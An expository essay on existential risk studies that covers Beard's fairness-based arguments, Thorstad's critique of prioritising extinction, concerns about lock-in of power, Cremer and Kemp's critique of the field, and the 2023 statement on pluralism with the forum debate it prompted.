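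Their argument also counts more against ordinary elections than against some other kinds of participation. A citizens' assembly, for example, can give a small group of people time and information that voters lack. On El Podcast, Kemp has discussed public deliberation and sortition, which means choosing decision-makers by lot, as alternatives. Whether assemblies would make better decisions about AI than experts or elected governments is an empirical question, and the answer would be important evidence for or against Beard's position.

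### The case for putting extinction first

Bostrom and Ord hold that preventing an existential catastrophe is far more important than reducing inequality because of the value of humanity's future. Suppose a fund can either save a million of the world's poorest people or reduce the chance of extinction this century by one in a million. Suppose also that humanity, if it survives, will last another thousand centuries with ten billion lives in each. That makes ten trillion future lives, so reducing the risk would save ten million lives in expectation, ten times as many as helping the poor would.

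Giving extra weight to the worst off does not easily change the result. Even if each poor person's life counted five times as much, reducing extinction risk would still be twice as good as helping the poor. With Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future lives, each poor person's life would have to count more than 500 times as much for helping the poor to be better.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this reasoning in *High risk, low reward* without relying on a special concern for equality. He points out that many people who want to put preventing extinction first also believe the risk of extinction is very high. If it stays high, humanity will probably not last long enough to have the vast future that makes survival so valuable.

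His simplest model gives each century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, this equals the value of only five centuries, which in the example contain 50 billion lives. Reducing the risk by one in a million is therefore worth 50,000 lives, and the fund would do twenty times as much good by saving the million poor people.

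The case for putting extinction first can recover if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall sharply once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. Thorstad's formula for this case gives the following values for the same one-in-a-million reduction, with a risk of 20% in each dangerous century:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
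|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 810,000 lives | 180,000 lives | 50,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 8 million lives | 1.4 million lives | 50,000 lives |
| 0.01% | 80 million lives | 13 million lives | 52,000 lives |

Reducing extinction risk is better than saving a million people only if the dangerous period is fairly short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect both conditions. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would reduce risk so much. Another argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety. In the economic model behind this argument, risk comes from consumption, but the risks that most worry pessimists come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes but might not protect them from a hostile AI.

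Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large gap, since AI is also one of the main reasons to think the present risk is high. His argument also leaves open how to divide help among people alive today. It makes spending on the poor more competitive with preventing extinction, but it does the same for anything else that benefits the present generation.

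### Lasting distributions of power

A single entity that ended the time of perils would hold extraordinary power. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that even people who care mainly about the long-run future should worry about this. They criticise Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, under which people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

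They imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, but following maxipok would still mean accepting it.

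Such choices could be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think this century may well "lock in" some distribution of power, because advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. They therefore suggest spreading power within the institutions that will govern artificial general intelligence, so that no company or country dominates. This gives longtermists a reason to care who governs AI even if inequality does not make extinction more likely.

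This concern is narrower than Beard's. MacAskill and Assadi care about power because it affects the value of the future, so they would have less reason to object to an injustice that faded within a century. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, suggests that most harmful lock-ins would leave the future with less than 10% of its possible value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. If so, preventing them is already a priority under Maxipok, and the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks.

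### Justice for its own sake

McLaughlin explains that most philosophers of climate justice base the duty to cut emissions on a much stricter limit than avoiding extinction. Some say that warming must not prolong global poverty, and others that everyone must still have access to basic goods such as food, education and healthcare. Warming would exceed these limits long before it threatened the species, so the duty would remain even if Ord is right that climate change is unlikely to end humanity.

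Beard gave a more general account of fairness before most of their work on disasters. *What Is Unfair about Unequal Brute Luck?* (Beard 2019) discusses luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In Beard's example, two couples start out equal. The Prudents work hard and save, while the Imprudents are lazy and become poorer. Under luck egalitarianism, this inequality is fair. But each couple then has a child, and the Imprudents' child has a worse start in life despite having done nothing to deserve it.

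Moving money from the Prudents to the Imprudents would give the children an equal start, but it would also reward the Imprudents for their laziness. Waiting until the children grow up and then compensating the poorer one would avoid this, but the harm of a poor childhood can be hard to undo. Beard treats the unequal luck itself as both bad and unfair, rather than only its effects on who ends up with what. Society should first try to remove the bad luck and compensate people only if that fails, so it should help the Imprudents while their child is young. Beard's later argument for helping uninsured Japanese homeowners also accepts that relief will sometimes go to people who made poor choices.

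Applied to global risk, this favours protecting vulnerable people before a catastrophe over compensating them afterwards. But Beard mentions preventable disasters only briefly, and says the standard form of luck egalitarianism would give the same advice about them, which is to do whatever most effectively stops people from being left worse off than those the disaster spared.

On Beard's account, bad luck that everyone shares equally may be terrible, but it is not unfair. A catastrophe that killed everyone at once would come close to this, although its victims would still have been unlucky compared with earlier generations. Fairness between living people is therefore a reason to give more weight to catastrophes that only some would survive. The reason to prevent sudden extinction has to come mainly from how bad it would be, and Beard does not say in the paper how to weigh that against unfairness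 when a society lacks the resources to address both.

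## Why Beard wants a pluralist field, and what critics say

People who disagree about how to weigh fairness against survival are also likely to disagree about which catastrophes matter most and how to study them. Beard wants the field to be pluralist rather than settle such disputes by adopting a single view. A pluralist field here means one that includes many methods, values, definitions and kinds of people, and spreads out the power to fund them.

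### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field has come from inside it. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp was at Beard's Cambridge centre when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They argue that the field's dominant approach, which they call techno-utopian, rests on values that most people do not share. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the long-run future.

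In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 members who responded were men. Neither survey measured what the general public believes, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas. They also accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they object to relying on such a view when so much about ethics, politics and the facts is uncertain.

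The values matter because they affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe, because it had not made major technological progress. Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined, and proposes that people first make the world safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. Extinction is easier to agree on, since almost everyone wants to avoid it. They therefore recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical questions of why extinction would be bad and what kind of society is best.

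Cremer and Kemp are also concerned about power. The main research centres are at a few elite universities and have several billionaires among their donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risk. Not all of the AI money went to work on existential risk.

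Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to review the policies that the field recommends, because citizens will bear the risks. They expect citizens to reject extreme measures, such as a surveillance system that Bostrom has discussed. In that system, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones so that officials could stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. However, elected governments can overreact too. Cremer and Kemp themselves cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as an example of fear eroding freedom. The case for citizens' assemblies therefore depends on their doing better than ordinary politics.

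In *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted the paper directly after the history Beard wrote with Torres. In their introduction, they summarise the paper's charge of elitism without saying whether they agree. They say the field still focuses heavily, and arguably too much, on dangers from technologies that many of its members want to develop, such as AI. They also compare common ideas about catastrophe to the story of Noah, in which one man is warned of the flood and saves his family. They prefer policies that give more people the power to prevent disasters together.

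### Beard's own reasons

Beard's writing on pluralism is mostly about how researchers work. In the *Afterword* (2023) to *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard describes the growing variety of approaches across the three waves as a natural result of the field's expansion. Beard wants the field to learn from other disciplines, traditions and cultures, including from researchers with no personal commitment to reducing global risk.

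As evidence of this variety, Beard points to the book's contributors, who include volcanologists, lawyers, AI specialists and NASA's planetary defence officer. Their range of disciplines is little evidence of variety in wealth, nationality or disability. Beard also observes that many of the newer researchers have converged on studying complex systems. If everyone did so, the field would have replaced one dominant approach with another.

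Beard treats some methods as better than others. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers use to estimate the probability of existential hazards. Beard and Hobson summarise the review as finding that no method is perfect and that the field would benefit from using more of them, but that researchers also need to apply each one more rigorously and openly. Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and Beard described the field as "at a crossroads" in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) and urged it to reflect on how it defines itself as a community, a science and a project for change.

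### The 2023 statement

The Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on pluralism from 11 to 14 May 2023. Three months later, some attendees released a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). Gideon Futerman of Oxford coordinated it and was its main author. Its 18 signatories included Beard, Maas, David Thorstad and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The signatories did not necessarily agree with every point.

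The signatories disagree even about what existential risk is, and some do not separate it from threats to the existence of particular communities. They think they can still learn from one another, and they give four reasons for wanting a pluralist field:

- Evidence about many existential risks is so sparse that it cannot show one approach to be the best, so researchers should hedge their bets by trying several.
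- Disagreement can lead people to ideas that none of them would have reached alone.
- Much of the work of reducing risk is political, and a varied community can build broader coalitions. Its members can support the same policy for different reasons.
- Nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right, so the field should include people who hold different ones.

Hedging makes most sense when extra work on a popular approach brings diminishing returns. Suppose a funder can support ten teams. If the tenth team using a popular method would mostly repeat the work of the other nine, a neglected method may be the better choice even if it is less likely to succeed. But sparse evidence does not make every neglected method promising, and someone still has to choose among them.

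The argument about coalitions also has limits. People with different values may agree to ban a dangerous weapon but are less likely to agree on how to divide a budget between AI safety and climate adaptation. The signatories accept that people will not always share political aims.

None of the four reasons depends on global injustice, but the signatories also say that inequality helps to explain why people see existential risk differently, and that it keeps many people with different views out of the field. The field can therefore look more united than it would if everyone with a stake in it could take part. The signatories want more variety in nationality, class, culture, gender, race and ability, and more opportunities for people outside the United States and Northern Europe. They add that newcomers should not have to join on terms set by those who already have power.

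They apply the same reasoning to funding. Because no individual can represent all the relevant values and methods, they want the power to support research to be spread across the community rather than left to "a few actors and funders". This would help only if the new decision-makers thought differently from the old ones, since ten funders with the same training and priorities might make much the same grants as one.

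The signatories concede that pluralism would take time and money, and that the most influential people would have to give up some power. It would also cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly, including on which risks should come first. Slow agreement is a particularly serious problem if a danger is close. The signatories judge that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but do not try to measure either.

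### Objections and Futerman's replies

Futerman posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, on 16 August 2023. Several commenters welcomed it, but others objected strongly. Futerman replied to many of them and made clear that the replies did not represent every signatory's views, so they are not evidence of what Beard thinks.

A commenter named Quinn complained that the statement praised pluralism without being specific. Quinn wanted a list of neglected approaches that deserve more attention, and another of those that should stay neglected. Futerman agreed that vagueness was a weakness, but said that people with such different views could not have signed anything more precise. The purpose, Futerman said, was to start a debate. Futerman then suggested some specific projects. Researchers could map how one disaster leads to another and look for the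 best places to intervene, or study how to weaken the organisations that create the most risk. They could also observe researchers and engineers at work, as anthropologists do, or develop a conservative political philosophy of existential risk based on Edmund Burke's ideas.

These suggestions answer part of Quinn's complaint, since a funder could act on them. But they were Futerman's personal choices and did not include approaches to avoid. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting*, a forum post from April 2024, was more concrete. It introduced models from disaster research and normal accident theory, which holds that some complex and tightly connected systems are inherently prone to failures that spread unpredictably. The post received 83 points from forum users, compared with 29 for the statement. Votes are a crude measure of quality, but the difference fits Quinn's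 view that readers wanted specifics.

Another commenter, John, argued that the signatories welcomed only some kinds of diversity, since the claim that differences are a strength, taken literally, would favour recruiting more homophobes, Trump supporters and people who want China to invade Taiwan. John suspected that the real aim was to make effective altruism more like other left-wing movements. Futerman rejected this as a misrepresentation and pointed out that the statement concerned the whole academic field, not effective altruism. But Futerman agreed that the community must have limits, and did not want it to include racists, homophobes or ableists. Futerman thought a more pluralist community would be better placed to decide where those limits should be.

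Someone can want more variety and still exclude people who would drive others away, so John's examples do not refute pluralism. Futerman's answer is less convincing on who should set the limits. The decision would depend on who was already in the community, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

John also argued that effective altruists are a tiny part of all the people trying to do good, and that most of these people already lean left and choose causes by how good they sound. If effective altruists became more like everyone else, their movement might be more varied, but the world would lose a distinctive approach. Existential Risk Studies could lose variety in the same way if every research centre tried to include every perspective. A field can also be pluralist by having centres that differ sharply from one another. The statement supports exchanges between groups with different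 views, but does not say how much each group should change.

John's third objection was that the signatories offered no test for how much diversity is enough. Almost everyone thinks that some kinds are useful and others harmful, so a general call for more gives little guidance. One commenter replied that people can reasonably see that a field needs more variety without knowing exactly how much. This is a good reply to the charge that the statement is empty, but it does not help a funder decide how much is enough.

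One commenter raised a related worry about merit, arguing that the more qualities a selection committee looks for, the less well it can select for each. The commenter wanted nationality not to affect who could take part in research, but was doubtful about choosing lower-scoring applicants because they came from under-represented groups. Futerman replied that the scores may be flawed because they reward novelty too little, and suggested a lottery among all proposals above a minimum standard. If 40 of 100 proposals met the standard and there was money for ten, each of the 40 would have a one-in-four chance. The funder's favourite theories would not influence the final choice, although they could still affect where the funder set the standard.

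Futerman also proposed funding more researchers in developing countries, partly because it can cost less. The commenter agreed about the cost and about taking more risks on unusual ideas, but expected applicants from rich countries to be ready to contribute sooner because they have had more opportunities to develop their skills. If the commenter is right, that would be a reason to pay for training as well as research.

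A commenter familiar with the Cambridge centre's internal discussions said that the critics of mainstream thinking whom outsiders associate with the centre do not represent most of its staff, but are more visible because of their activism. They can crowd out less forceful people with other unusual views. Futerman accepted this, admitted to being "quite loud", and hoped that spreading control over funding would help. It might not if the loudest people also won seats on the new committees. A lottery would address the problem more directly, because being persuasive would not improve an applicant's chances once a proposal had met the standard.

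### GCRI's statement

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research organisation, has its own statement on pluralism. It appears to be older than the 2023 statement, since GCRI titled its February 2022 newsletter "Ukraine & Pluralism". GCRI expects people to have a variety of views on an issue as important as global catastrophic risk, and believes that considering a range of them will improve understanding of the risks and of the options for reducing them. Like the 2023 signatories, it supports several types of pluralism. The 2023 statement came from individuals at many institutions, who committed themselves to changing the field and asked its most powerful members to give up some of their influence.

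In its *August 2023 Newsletter*, GCRI also invited people to join a programme of career advice and collaboration, with diversity and inclusion as one of five themes. The previous year's programme had been open to people anywhere in the world and at any career stage, and could involve as little as a single call. Such a programme can make it easier to enter the field, but it does not affect who controls the large grants. GCRI had reported in December 2022 that the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company with philanthropic links to the field, had brought it disruption and scrutiny. Dependence on a few donors is therefore a practical danger as well as a question of fairness.

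### Developments since 2023

The effort continued in March 2024, when CSER published the principles that Beard, Ord and Tallinn signed. The Future of Humanity Institute, the institution most closely associated with Bostrom's approach, closed the next month. It had also employed Cremer and Sandberg and helped to host the workshop. Its closure removed a powerful centre but did not necessarily make the field more pluralist, because researchers with different views also lost a place to meet.

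Researchers publish about 150 documents a year on global catastrophic and existential risk. Most of the research takes place in the United States and the United Kingdom, and a small group of authors writes many of the articles. In a field this small and concentrated, journal editors can make a noticeable difference. According to their Foresight Institute profile, Beard identifies and supports new cross-disciplinary research as a member of the editorial board of *Futures*. The journal had already published the frameworks by Avin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues that helped establish the systems-based wave. An editor can bring unfamiliar work to readers, but researchers still need funding, and neither the principles nor Beard's anthology changed who makes the grants.
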